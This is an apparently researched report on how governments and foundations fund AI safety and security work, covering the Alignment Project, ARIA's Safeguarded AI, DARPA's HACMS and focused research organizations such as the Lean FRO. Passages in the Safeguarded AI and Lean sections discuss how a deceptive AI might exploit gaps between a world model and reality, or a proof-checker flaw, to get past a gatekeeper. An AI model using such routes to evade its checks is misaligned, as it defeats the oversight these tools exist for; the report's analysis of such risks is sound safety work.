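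Grantees typically cannot negotiate the grant agreement. If a researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. If a team cannot finish, the funders may ask for some of the money back. The grant covers salaries, including those of doctoral students on the project. It does not cover training for the team, even though experienced researchers are scarce. Grantees keep their intellectual property and give the fund a free licence to use it.

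The institute also advised that projects it paid for directly should last four to six months, probably because the British government's financial year ends in March, four months after the planned decisions. Applicants pointed out that they could not recruit anyone in the two weeks allowed between signing and starting. The institute replied that they could include hiring time in their plans and, if necessary, ask for a later start. Even the 24 months recommended for the longest projects is less than the three years of general support that Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio.

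### The second round

In February 2026 the government announced that a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* now states that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds, and some will have planned around a competition that did not take place. Academics deciding whether to move into alignment from another discipline need to know that funding will be available in three years, and a single round cannot give them that assurance.

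Safety research is still needed. In November 2026 the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A month earlier, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, but set no figure for outside grants, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included £165 million for defences against biological threats, six times the size of the Alignment Project, with £100 million of it for a laboratory that will use AI to detect such threats.

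The institute has run two smaller grant schemes. The first, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, financial markets and power grids. According to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, the scheme totals £8.5 million, including £4 million for a first phase of 20 projects. The second, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5 million for work on problems such as AI-enabled cyber attacks and misuse. The institute offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project and planned to decide within about ten weeks of an application. It also asked for research that would not otherwise happen, though reviewers can rarely check an applicant's claim to meet this condition.

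Canada set up its AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The research organization CIFAR runs the institute's programme for outside researchers, and both organizations also back the Alignment Project.

### The United States

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It covered systems that contain machine learning, such as driverless cars, and the NSF asked researchers for strong evidence of safety rather than good average performance. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures shared the cost, and the first awards totalled $10.9 million.

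In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. DARPA, the defence research agency, was to lead it with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The plan could only recommend the programme, because Congress controls federal spending. Britain opened its Alignment Project a week later with money already committed.

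CAISI, part of the US government's standards agency, is the closest American counterpart to the British institute, but it mainly tests AI models for security risks rather than making grants. It is also AI companies' main point of contact in the government. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security and competitiveness.

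A new name may not harm anyone's research, but political change can also end grants that are already under way. In spring 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand such grants, most of them unrelated to AI. Foundation funding can also disappear, as it did for the FTX Future Fund's grantees. Researchers funded by both government and foundations are safer than those who rely on only one, because a fall in share prices and a change of government rarely coincide.

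### Two proposals for federal research

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a research consortium under DARPA and the NSF. The plan is not government policy. AI companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models, which would let academics study models they otherwise could not. In return, the companies would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, early access to the results and full commercial rights. However, companies might steer the consortium towards problems they would have paid to solve anyway.

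To avoid slow procurement, the consortium would use Other Transaction Authority, which lets agencies sign agreements outside the usual contracting rules. For early-stage ideas, Kraprayoon proposes using existing NSF schemes that let staff award small grants without outside peer review. An earlier scheme of this kind produced transformative results in more than 10 percent of projects, according to the memo, but that figure is hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary grants.

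The memo also proposes a fellowship that would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants its fellows hand out. Some fellows would be doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and others would be researchers who spend a fixed term in government choosing small grants. The second group would ease the shortage of grant-makers, which the large foundations also face. Agencies could start without new legislation by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money to security and assurance. This might also help because some of the money would come out of work that makes AI more capable. But only Congress could give the fellowship a secure budget.

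The Institute for Progress made a broader proposal in 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Any agreement to slow down would need a way to check that others were keeping to it. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI and industry would lead together. It would:

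- coordinate the building of test facilities where government, companies and non-profits could try out verification hardware;
- run prize competitions with philanthropic money;
- coordinate the construction of a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify.

Alongside the consortium, DARPA and the NSF would start research programmes on verification. CAISI would receive at least $84 million a year, more than eight times what Congress allowed for its predecessor in 2024.

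Verification is a strong case for government involvement. A company gains little by proving that it complies with an agreement that does not yet exist, and a rival state is unlikely to trust a company's claims about its own data centres. Industry's role in leading the consortium is harder to justify, because companies would be helping to design the instruments used to inspect them. However, they know the hardware and would have to install whatever the consortium develops. One remedy would be to have researchers with no stake in the companies try to defeat each device before anyone relies on it, and to publish how often they succeed.

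## Programmes run by a single director: DARPA and ARIA's Safeguarded AI

At DARPA, one person chooses which projects to fund, whereas Britain's Alignment Project left the final choice to a selection board. The agency hires a programme director (which it calls a programme manager) for a few years and gives them a budget and a technical goal. Britain copied the model in 2023 with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project.

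### From thesis to phases

A director first writes a thesis setting out what should become technically possible and why an attempt might work now. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current thesis, lists ARIA's three conditions. The new capability must change what people think is possible or valuable, have the potential for very large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to appear without ARIA. The last condition makes the director consider, before ARIA spends anything, what difference the money would make.

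The director then splits the goal into technical areas, each with its own call for proposals, because different parts of the work need different people. Mathematicians can design a language for describing a power grid, but somebody else has to train an AI system to use it, and an engineer who knows the grid has to judge the result.

Outside experts review the proposals, but their scores do not decide which ones are funded. In the call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA expects applicants to be very strong on some criteria and weaker on others, and the director recommends a portfolio that makes sense as a whole. A director can back a plan that most reviewers dislike, or pick three teams because their methods would fail for different reasons. The Alignment Project, by contrast, required every proposal to meet all five of its criteria.

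Teams usually work in phases, and the director drops some teams between phases. Suppose each approach to a problem has an independent one-in-three chance of working. A funder that gives two teams £3.5 million each spends £7 million and has a 56 percent chance of at least one success. A director could instead give six teams £500,000 each for a first phase, then £3 million each to the best two. This costs £9 million, but if the first phase shows which approaches work, the chance of at least one success rises to 91 percent. Spending per successful programme falls from about £12.6 million to £9.9 million. The advantage shrinks if first-phase results are poor predictors of second-phase success.

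The director can stop a project early or move its money elsewhere. An ordinary grant-maker can refuse a renewal but seldom changes the goal halfway through. This freedom makes the whole programme depend on one person's judgment, and teams cannot be sure that next year's work will still be wanted.

### HACMS, the precedent

Much of the confidence behind Safeguarded AI comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The thesis of HACMS was that formal verification could make vehicle software much harder to hack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA tested this on pairs of vehicles. Every researcher had access to one vehicle in each pair, and specialists would later apply the same methods to the other, which was a restricted product. For aircraft, the pair was a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird,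 a helicopter with room for up to two pilots.

DARPA first gave a red team of professional attackers six weeks with each vehicle's documents and source code. The attackers found serious flaws in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The programme then ran in three 18-month phases, and the red team returned at the end of each. The rules barred physical access and assumed that the hardware worked correctly, but the attackers knew everything about the design.

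In the first phase, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it was memory safe, meaning an attacker could not use a malformed input to read or overwrite the computer's memory. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that any valid message reaching it would eventually take effect. The new version lacked a few functions, including about a fifth of the satellite navigation. The red team spent six weeks trying to break into it and failed.

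The second phase was closer to real engineering, where replacing all the old software is impractical. Researchers put an unverified camera program and the Linux operating system in one partition of the quadcopter's mission computer and the critical code in another. They separated the partitions with seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to everything else) that a team in Australia had already proved correct. This time DARPA gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. The team destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the partition or affect the flight. The Little Bird also flew with the new software, 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

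In the third phase, researchers added a verified geofence, software that keeps an aircraft inside a set area. It still worked when a supposed maintenance worker loaded malicious code, and when a camera arrived with malicious code already installed.

These results are strong but have some limits. Fisher led the programme and her two co-authors worked at DARPA, so this is the funder's own account, though the quadcopter's code is public. Six weeks without a successful attack does not prove that no attack exists, and the rules kept the attackers away from the hardware. The mathematical proofs cover every possible input, but only under their assumptions, so the red team was most useful for checking those assumptions.

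### Why verified software did not spread

The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team needed two person-years to design and write the software, 11 to prove it correct and nine more to improve its tools. ARIA gives a higher total of about 27 person-years. The two sources also differ by a factor of two on another verified program, so all these totals are rough.

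Even the 11 person-years would be prohibitive for most software. At the same rate, a program of ten million lines would need 11,000 person-years of proof. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal methods experts worldwide at under 5,000, so the proof would take all of them more than two years. It would probably take even longer, because proof effort has tended to grow faster than program size.

Part of the difficulty is stating what the software should do. A correct compiler is one that translates a program into machine instructions that behave as the original does, but nobody can describe a correct microkernel so briefly. Proofs also fail to help when their assumptions are wrong. Researchers who tested the verified compiler CompCert with random programs found no bugs in its verified core, but they did find bugs in an unverified part and in the compiler's description of the hardware.

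Engineers can reduce the cost of verification by verifying only the few components on which everything else relies and isolating the rest, as they did with the camera program in HACMS. But somebody still has to pay for the work, and software companies have little incentive to do so because they seldom bear the cost of their products' flaws. Verification can also delay a product's release and usually makes the product run slightly slower.

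The hope behind HACMS was that military buyers would start requiring proofs, which would give contractors a reason to acquire the skills and use them in civilian products such as insulin pumps. Adoption was slow. More than seven years after Fisher and colleagues published their account of the programme, *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that the agency was still pushing the armed forces to use its resilient software tools. A programme director can fund a convincing demonstration but has no power over what other parts of government buy.

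### The 2024 design of Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", was Safeguarded AI's first director. He published his thesis in early 2024, and work began that summer. He wanted to formally verify AI systems that control things in the physical world, and to show governments and companies a safer way to deploy powerful AI. ARIA (2025) describes the plan as combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to produce quantitative safety guarantees.

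For an electricity grid, for example, engineers would use AI to help them write a world model, which is a mathematical description of the power stations, the lines and the uncertain demand. People would then write a safety specification, such as a requirement that the AI keep the probability of a blackout below one in a thousand. An AI system would propose a controller for the grid and supply a proof certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification in that world model. A gatekeeper would check the certificate and allow the controller to run only if the check succeeds.

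One kind of certificate is a danger score V for every possible state of the grid. It must meet three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every blackout.
- In every other state, the expected value of V one step later is no higher than V now.

It then follows that

probability of a blackout ≤ V(starting state)

If the grid starts with a score of 0.001, the average score can never rise above 0.001. A blackout brings the score to at least 1, so the probability of a blackout can be at most one in a thousand, because a higher probability would push the average above 0.001. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and one of the programme's projects at the University of Birmingham studies certificates of this type.

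Finding a suitable V for a large grid may be far beyond a human mathematician, but an AI system can train a neural network to represent one. Checking the three conditions is much easier than finding V, so the gatekeeper can be a small, well-understood program, and nobody has to trust the AI that did the search. Even a deceptive AI trying to cause a blackout could not get a false certificate past a sound checker.

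The AI might still exploit a difference between the world model and the world. If the engineers forgot that a fault in the telephone network can disable a substation, a controller could have a valid certificate and still black out a city. Software can watch for measurements that do not fit the model and hand over to a backup controller, but it may notice too late. The method also needs a domain that people can describe mathematically. An assistant that gives advice on any subject has no obvious world model, because its effects depend on what people do with the advice.

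### How the programme divided its money

Dalrymple split the work into three technical areas. ARIA has since renumbered them, so the table uses their names.

| Original area | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, now called tooling | Build the language, the software and the interfaces for writing models and checking proofs | Continued with a wider scope and an extra £18m |
| Machine learning | Give £18m to one non-profit to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled in November 2025 |
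| Applications | Try the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | First phase continued, second phase cancelled, then a £20m call for cybersecurity |

The tooling area started with 22 theory projects, listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. These projects were all meant to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA wanted a single definition about as long as a dissertation. Much of the work uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. It is used because a power grid combines continuous physics, random weather and ordinary software, and existing languages tend to handle only one of these well. The list includes independent researchers and universities in Britain, Italy and Estonia. Later calls brought in teams to build the software, design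 the interfaces and study who should decide which risks are acceptable.

The machine-learning award was unusual because it would have put nearly a third of the budget into one organization, which had to be a non-profit with strong governance and security. ARIA planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, then choose among them.

Nine teams took part in the first phase of applications. Oxford researchers led two of the projects (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, worked on pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how medicines move from factory to patient, and looked for the places where a gatekeeper would be most useful.

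### November 2025: stopping an £18 million award

As the deadline for full machine-learning proposals approached, Dalrymple doubted that he would fund any of them. Over the previous twelve months, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the independent evaluator METR had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund, even without ARIA's funding.

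In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that he could cancel a competition so close to its deadline. When he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling area.

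The toolkit was to receive more funding. Dalrymple now wanted it to include tools for verifying software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical control systems. AI companies could also use these tools as training material. As a first demonstration, he suggested a formally verified firewall for water systems, power grids and air traffic control, where links that once ran over private wires now run over the internet.

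### The second cancellation and a new director

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications. The first-phase teams could finish their work as scheduled, and ARIA said it might extend a few of the best projects.

Its reasons went beyond the speed of AI progress. The 2024 plan had left open the possibility that companies would not make the most dangerous general-purpose AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have become the normal way to use powerful AI. By 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* considered this hypothesis false. A gatekeeper protects society much less if anyone can use an equally powerful AI without one.

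Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann replaced him as director. She had worked on the programme since before its launch and had effectively been running it alongside him, so the change caused little disruption. Existing contracts in the tooling area did not change.

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 gives two reasons for the change of course. The first, which Dalrymple also gave, is that AI had advanced faster than expected. The second is that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The original programme was meant to help create that agreement by showing that the method worked. Ammann instead wants to make society more resilient to whatever AI systems companies release.

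This is a large change of purpose, from alignment and control towards cyber defence. A verified firewall can protect a water company from an attacker who uses AI, but it does not prevent a developer from deploying an AI system that nobody can control. Some of the new work still serves part of the old aim, because it concerns software for containing AI agents.

### Blue teams and a red team

ARIA opened a £20 million cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026 for three to six blue teams to build software components that organizations could use in practice, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. A separate red team would attack everything they built. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA essay, compares the ambition to the worldwide effort to repair computers before the year 2000.

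The case for trying again is that AI can now do much of the work that made seL4 so expensive. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for each of which AI models had to write a program and a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean. Later models are stronger. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, while a blue team has to decide what a secure component should do, which was a large part of the difficulty with seL4.

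One of ARIA's suggested targets is SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to most of the world's servers. A single flaw in it can give attackers control of millions of machines. A team could start by verifying the part that reads incoming messages and checks who is logging in, and later attempt a complete replacement. ARIA also suggests verifying proof checkers, because an AI system searching extensively for proofs may accidentally find a flaw that makes the checker accept a false one.

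Each project runs in eight-week cycles. The blue team builds and verifies for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and in the last week the blue team studies the attack and agrees a new target with the director's staff. ARIA chose short cycles because it cannot predict what AI systems will be able to verify in a year. The programme ends in November 2027, which leaves time for about seven cycles. ARIA expected a blue team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. That is up to £1.4 million over seven cycles, close to half of a typical £3 million award.

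ARIA was quick here as well, limiting applications to five pages and telling applicants to expect an answer within a month of the deadline. Applicants had to do most of the work in Britain unless they had a strong reason not to. Teams own what they build but must publish their specifications and proofs, because nobody else can trust a proof without seeing what it proves. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its software a year after finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. The published account of HACMS describes no comparably direct way to prevent good work from going unused.

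By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects, more than the three to six it had planned. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In early December ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still listed the successful teams as due to be announced in the coming months. Teams that started on time in September should have faced their first attack by the end of October, but no results appear to be public.

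The size of the awards is also unclear. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants to the October round, lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per blue team. Eight awards at the lowest figure would use the entire £20 million and leave nothing for the red team's contract, which ARIA put at £2 million to £3 million. Either some awards are smaller or ARIA has added money. In May, Ammann wrote that the applications area still had funds to allocate.

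Eight projects could also strain the testing. ARIA expected the red team to handle three to five blue teams at a time. If it has to attack eight systems in each of seven cycles, a £2.5 million contract pays about £45,000 per attack, including the time spent following the blue team's work. With four systems, it would pay twice as much per attack. HACMS's attackers had six weeks at the end of each phase, compared with one week here. The new red team can watch each system being built and has AI to help it, so it may achieve more in a week than HACMS's attackers could. Still, a system that survives one week has passed an easier test than the quadcopter did, and ARIA would do well to have the best components attacked for longer before anyone installs them.

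### A quick correction or a plan overtaken by events

Cancelling the machine-learning award was probably right. Dalrymple predicted that AI companies would soon provide the missing abilities, and events have supported him. By May 2026 Ammann could cite an AI model that had rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program by itself, which would have taken a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. An organization that spent 2026 hiring staff and training its own specialized models would have been competing with companies whose budgets were hundreds of times larger.

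The timing also kept the cost low. ARIA had paid for some proposals but had not yet created a non-profit with employees, leases and a multi-year budget. Stopping the project a year later would have been much harder. A conventional grant programme might well have chosen the best proposal, because the competition was nearly over and everyone expected a winner.

The other view is that a sound plan should have lasted longer. Safeguarded AI existed because AI might soon become very powerful, yet its 2024 thesis depended on progress being slow enough for a new non-profit to contribute. The hope for international agreement was weaker still, since it relied on governments and companies that ARIA could not influence. Reviewers might have raised both points in 2024. The agency lost little money, but applicants lost months of work, and the nine applications teams lost a second phase that some must have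 been counting on.

Nobody has yet shown that a gatekeeper can safely let an advanced AI run part of a real power grid, and the programme no longer plans the large trials that would have tested this. The first-phase projects may give a partial answer. If AI companies or governments become interested in gatekeepers again, another funder will have to pay for those trials.

The speed of the decision also has a drawback. A handful of people inside ARIA decided what to do with £18 million in a couple of conversations. They knew the subject and seem to have chosen well, but the same procedure would let a director abandon a good project on a hunch. A director can also avoid failing by changing the goal. HACMS kept the same vehicles and the same kind of attack for four and a half years, so anyone could see whether it had worked. Safeguarded AI changed its main goal after two years, and its blue teams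 choose a new target every eight weeks. ARIA could make the results easier to judge by publishing each target before work starts and each attack report afterwards, including the failures.

### What the programme has delivered so far

Most of the output so far is preparatory. By August 2026, seven of the 22 theory projects had closed and 15 were active, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of grantees. One of the closed projects was to work on the representation that underlies the whole system. ARIA is still building and testing the open-source toolkit. The supply-chain team has working models and industrial partners but has not yet made deliveries cheaper or more punctual.

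Existing proof software is designed for a human user who writes one file at a time. Ammann's toolkit would let many AI agents work on the same model in parallel and would store a theorem only after its proof had passed the checker. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, where a mistake would make a correct proof worthless. She compares the goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. If the comparison holds, the main benefits will come years after the programme, from the work of people ARIA did not fund.

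Its cybersecurity work will be easier to measure, because seL4 provides a baseline. A blue team of four working for a six-week cycle puts in a little under half a person-year, enough to prove about 400 lines of code correct at seL4's rate. If the team verifies a comparable 10,000-line component in that time, it will have cut the human effort by a factor of more than 20, though it will also have spent up to £200,000 on computing. If the component then survives a serious attack, ARIA will have good evidence that AI has removed the obstacle that held HACMS back.

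Adoption will take longer to judge. ARIA estimates that a robust solution to purely technical cyber attacks would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. It assumes that such attacks cause 30 to 40 percent of losses of several trillion pounds, and that the solution would stop them. Both the total and the share are uncertain, but the £20 million would be well spent if it prevented even a tiny fraction of that damage for one year, which it can do only if companies install the software. Maintenance will also need a budget after 2027, when the director, the red team and the regular cycles will be gone, and Ammann lists this among her open questions.

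### ARIA's other AI programmes

A newer ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, concerns AI agents that must interact securely with one another. Its first call, ARIA (2026), offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects of three to 18 months. One track funds three research centres and four to 12 smaller teams to do basic research on replacing security based on testing with security based on proof. ARIA also runs Scaling Compute, which aims to make AI hardware about a thousand times cheaper. Cheaper hardware would help attackers as much as it would help the blue teams pay for their proofs.

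## Focused research organizations

A focused research organization (FRO) is a new non-profit whose staff work full time on one tool, dataset or method. The whole budget goes to that organization, whereas a programme director spreads a budget across several teams, most of which already belong to a university or a company. One FRO can cost as much as Britain's Alignment Project, which supports 60 teams.

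### The gap between universities and companies

Turning an academic proof checker into a tool that ordinary software engineers can use takes compiler engineers, technical writers and people to answer bug reports, all working on the same code for years. A university group consists largely of doctoral students, who need publications, and improvements such as clearer error messages don't produce them. A start-up could hire the engineers, but its investors would want it to charge for the tool, so fewer people would use it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a general pattern in which academic careers discourage large teams and work that may yield no papers, while the profit motive rules out public goods.

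Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, scientists and former FAS fellows, proposed FROs in a 2020 policy memo as a way for federal agencies to fill this gap. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a later Nature article by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, also argued for FROs. It suggested total funding of $20 million to $100 million over about five years, with milestones fixed in advance, such as a tenfold improvement in the resolution of a measuring system.

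FROs have been a little more modest in practice. Marblestone and Gamick report in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that an FRO usually has 10 to 30 full-time staff and $20 million to $50 million in funding, and runs for three to seven years. They had copied rigid milestones from DARPA's contracts but dropped them because nobody could forecast the right ones years ahead. An FRO now has a fixed final goal, a few points at which it may decide to stop, and near-term targets that the team revises several times a year.

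Each FRO is supposed to plan from the start for what happens after it closes. A permanent foundation, a government body or a company might take over its tool.

Marblestone tests a proposal by asking whether an existing institution could do the work if it had more money. If so, the project probably shouldn't be an FRO. Nor, probably, should a project that is too broad, as "solve alignment" would be. A tamper-proof monitor for AI chips might qualify, since a team could say exactly what it would build and who would install it.

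### Convergent Research's record

Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to launch FROs. It finds founders and donors, sits on the FROs' boards and helps reorganize their leadership when necessary. Convergent's *About us* reports almost $400 million from more than 30 donors for almost a dozen FROs. Convergent lists ten by name, so the average is around $40 million, less whatever Convergent spends on itself. The donors include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but most of the ten FROs work on biology, neuroscience or climate, and none describes AI safety as its main purpose.

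In FAS's December 2025 interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone listed the main results. One FRO had released the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets in the body. Another had published a global atlas of how efficiently the ocean would absorb carbon dioxide if people made seawater more alkaline. A third had improved the cost-performance of protein analysis 27-fold. In the same interview, Rodriques gave hundredfold cheaper protein analysis as an example of what an FRO should aim for, so the 27-fold improvement is large but perhaps some way short of the goal.

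Reports of failures are much harder to find. Marblestone said that a few FROs had become new non-profits and that the first major commercial spin-outs would come soon, but didn't name any. Convergent's list doesn't give the status of any of its ten FROs. Marblestone and Gamick write openly about trouble with milestones, inexperienced managers and raising money halfway through a project, but they don't name an FRO that closed early or missed its goals. Some of these ten high-risk projects have almost certainly fallen short. Until Convergent publishes each FRO's original targets beside its results, the record consists mainly of successes chosen by the people who run the programme.

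### The Lean FRO

The FRO closest to AI safety maintains Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write programs, mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013. In 2023, he and Sebastian Ullrich set up the Lean FRO under Convergent, with a five-year mission to make Lean faster, easier to use and eventually self-supporting.

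No total budget for the Lean FRO appears to be public. According to *Report from the FRO* (Breitner, 2025), Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave it $5 million in July 2025, and the team had about 20 members that autumn. If each member costs $250,000 a year, the gift would cover roughly one year, and five years at that size would cost $25 million, near the bottom of the usual range.

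The team has built new proof automation, a new compiler, a standard library and a reference manual. Lean FRO (2026) reports more than 250,000 installations of Lean and over 9,000 software repositories that depend on it, and lists Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. One person may install Lean several times, so it has fewer users than installations.

The most demanding test so far came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

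- The statement was the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, the community's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiled without errors for dozens of people, who all obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted the export, including Lean's own kernel and others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

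The Lean FRO deserves part of the credit for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* lists handling million-line proofs among its targets, and this proof was 17 times longer. But Lean was ten years old when the FRO began, a separate community built Mathlib, and the certificate doesn't depend only on the FRO's kernel. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independently written Rust checker accepted the whole export in under half an hour.

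The extra checkers matter because any one checker can be flawed. In July 2026 Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) announced a fix for a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The Rust checker did not share the flaw, but it had recently had a different one, and the researcher who found the kernel's flaw showed that a single fake proof could exploit both. A gatekeeper like ARIA's would give no protection against an AI that could write such a proof. The Lean FRO also promised to invest in more independent checkers. Two of the checkers that later accepted the Riemann proof come with a proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided standard set theory is sound.

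Lean is less mature for verifying ordinary software, which matters more for cyber defence than number theory does. In the benchmark that ARIA cites, AI models succeeded far less often in Lean than in Dafny. Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 still included completing some basic tools for software verification. The plan covers six months instead of the usual year because the field was changing too fast for annual planning. The team decided against building a debugger because AI agents were already good at finding bugs without one.

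### How projects are found

Convergent asks scientists what is holding their field back, then looks for missing tools that many projects would need. It chose Lean this way, on the hunch that better infrastructure for mathematics would help many other sciences. Marblestone and Gamick estimate that 100 to 200 such gaps exist. At $20 million to $50 million each, filling them all would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion.

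An open call is another way to find projects. Convergent ran one with ARIA that drew nearly 100 applications, and five teams won places in a six-month residency to develop their plans. One team worked on hardware for governing AI. Marblestone expected the residency to lead to one or two new British FROs in 2026.

*The Launch Sequence* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) in August and September, contains 16 proposals, seven of them on security, for projects such as pathogen detection, hardware-based verification and protecting AI models from foreign states. Some call for an FRO, while others need a government programme or a change in policy.

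In January 2026 IFP turned the collection into a rolling call. Anyone can send a pitch of 200 to 400 words. If a pitch is promising, IFP asks for an outline, then spends 8 to 14 weeks working with the author on a plan of under 2,000 words. It pays the author $10,000 on publication and looks for donors and a project leader. People who have an idea but no time to develop it can earn $1,000 if IFP publishes a plan based on it. The call is a cheap way to get ideas from people who would never write a full proposal, and it makes finding founders part of the funder's job.

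IFP's advisers include Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme, and Kathleen Fisher, the former head of HACMS who now runs ARIA. A good plan can therefore reach funders quickly, but a few well-connected people may decide both which ideas get developed and which get funded.

IFP reports that the first 16 proposals led to a federal programme, two bills in or on their way to Congress, a philanthropic fund for buying biotech companies' technical documents, and some exploratory grants. IFP also counts authors who are "continuing to build their solutions", such as Simon Grimm, who works on pathogen detection at SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory. Most of these authors would probably have continued anyway.

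### The Great Refactor

Herbie Bradley's proposal, the Great Refactor, would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source software in a memory-safe language such as Rust, with a goal of 100 million lines before 2030.

Much of the world's basic software is written in C or C++. A C program might set aside 100 bytes of memory for a user's name. If an attacker sends 200 bytes and the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra 100 overwrite whatever lies next in memory, and a skilled attacker can use them to take control of the program. By default, Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs, and the program stops if it tries to write past the end of the space. Stopping can still cause an outage, but the attacker doesn't get control.

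Rewriting gives a weaker guarantee than formal verification, because a memory-safe program can still fail to ask for a password. But it is far cheaper, since the old program already shows what the new one should do and nobody has to write a specification. A translator can run both versions on millions of inputs and look for differences, although some differences will be bugs that other software relies on.

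Rewriting widely used open-source libraries looks well suited to a focused research organization (FRO). Thousands of companies use the same libraries, but none has much reason to pay for rewriting them, and the work would involve too little research to interest a university.

However, a team that started in January 2027 would have to finish more than 90,000 lines every day to reach the goal in time. If a careful reviewer can read 1,000 lines a day, checking that work by hand would take about 90 reviewers, three times the staff of a large FRO. The checking must therefore be almost as automated as the translation. A typical FRO budget would allow 20 to 50 cents per line for everything, which is less unrealistic than it sounds now that AI agents have made rewriting code much cheaper.

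Adoption may be harder than translation. Volunteers maintain many of these libraries, and some will not want to look after AI-written code in a language they don't know. If they refuse, the non-profit has to maintain its own version and persuade users to switch. A few important libraries that people install would do more good than 100 million lines that nobody uses, so the number of lines translated is a poor milestone.

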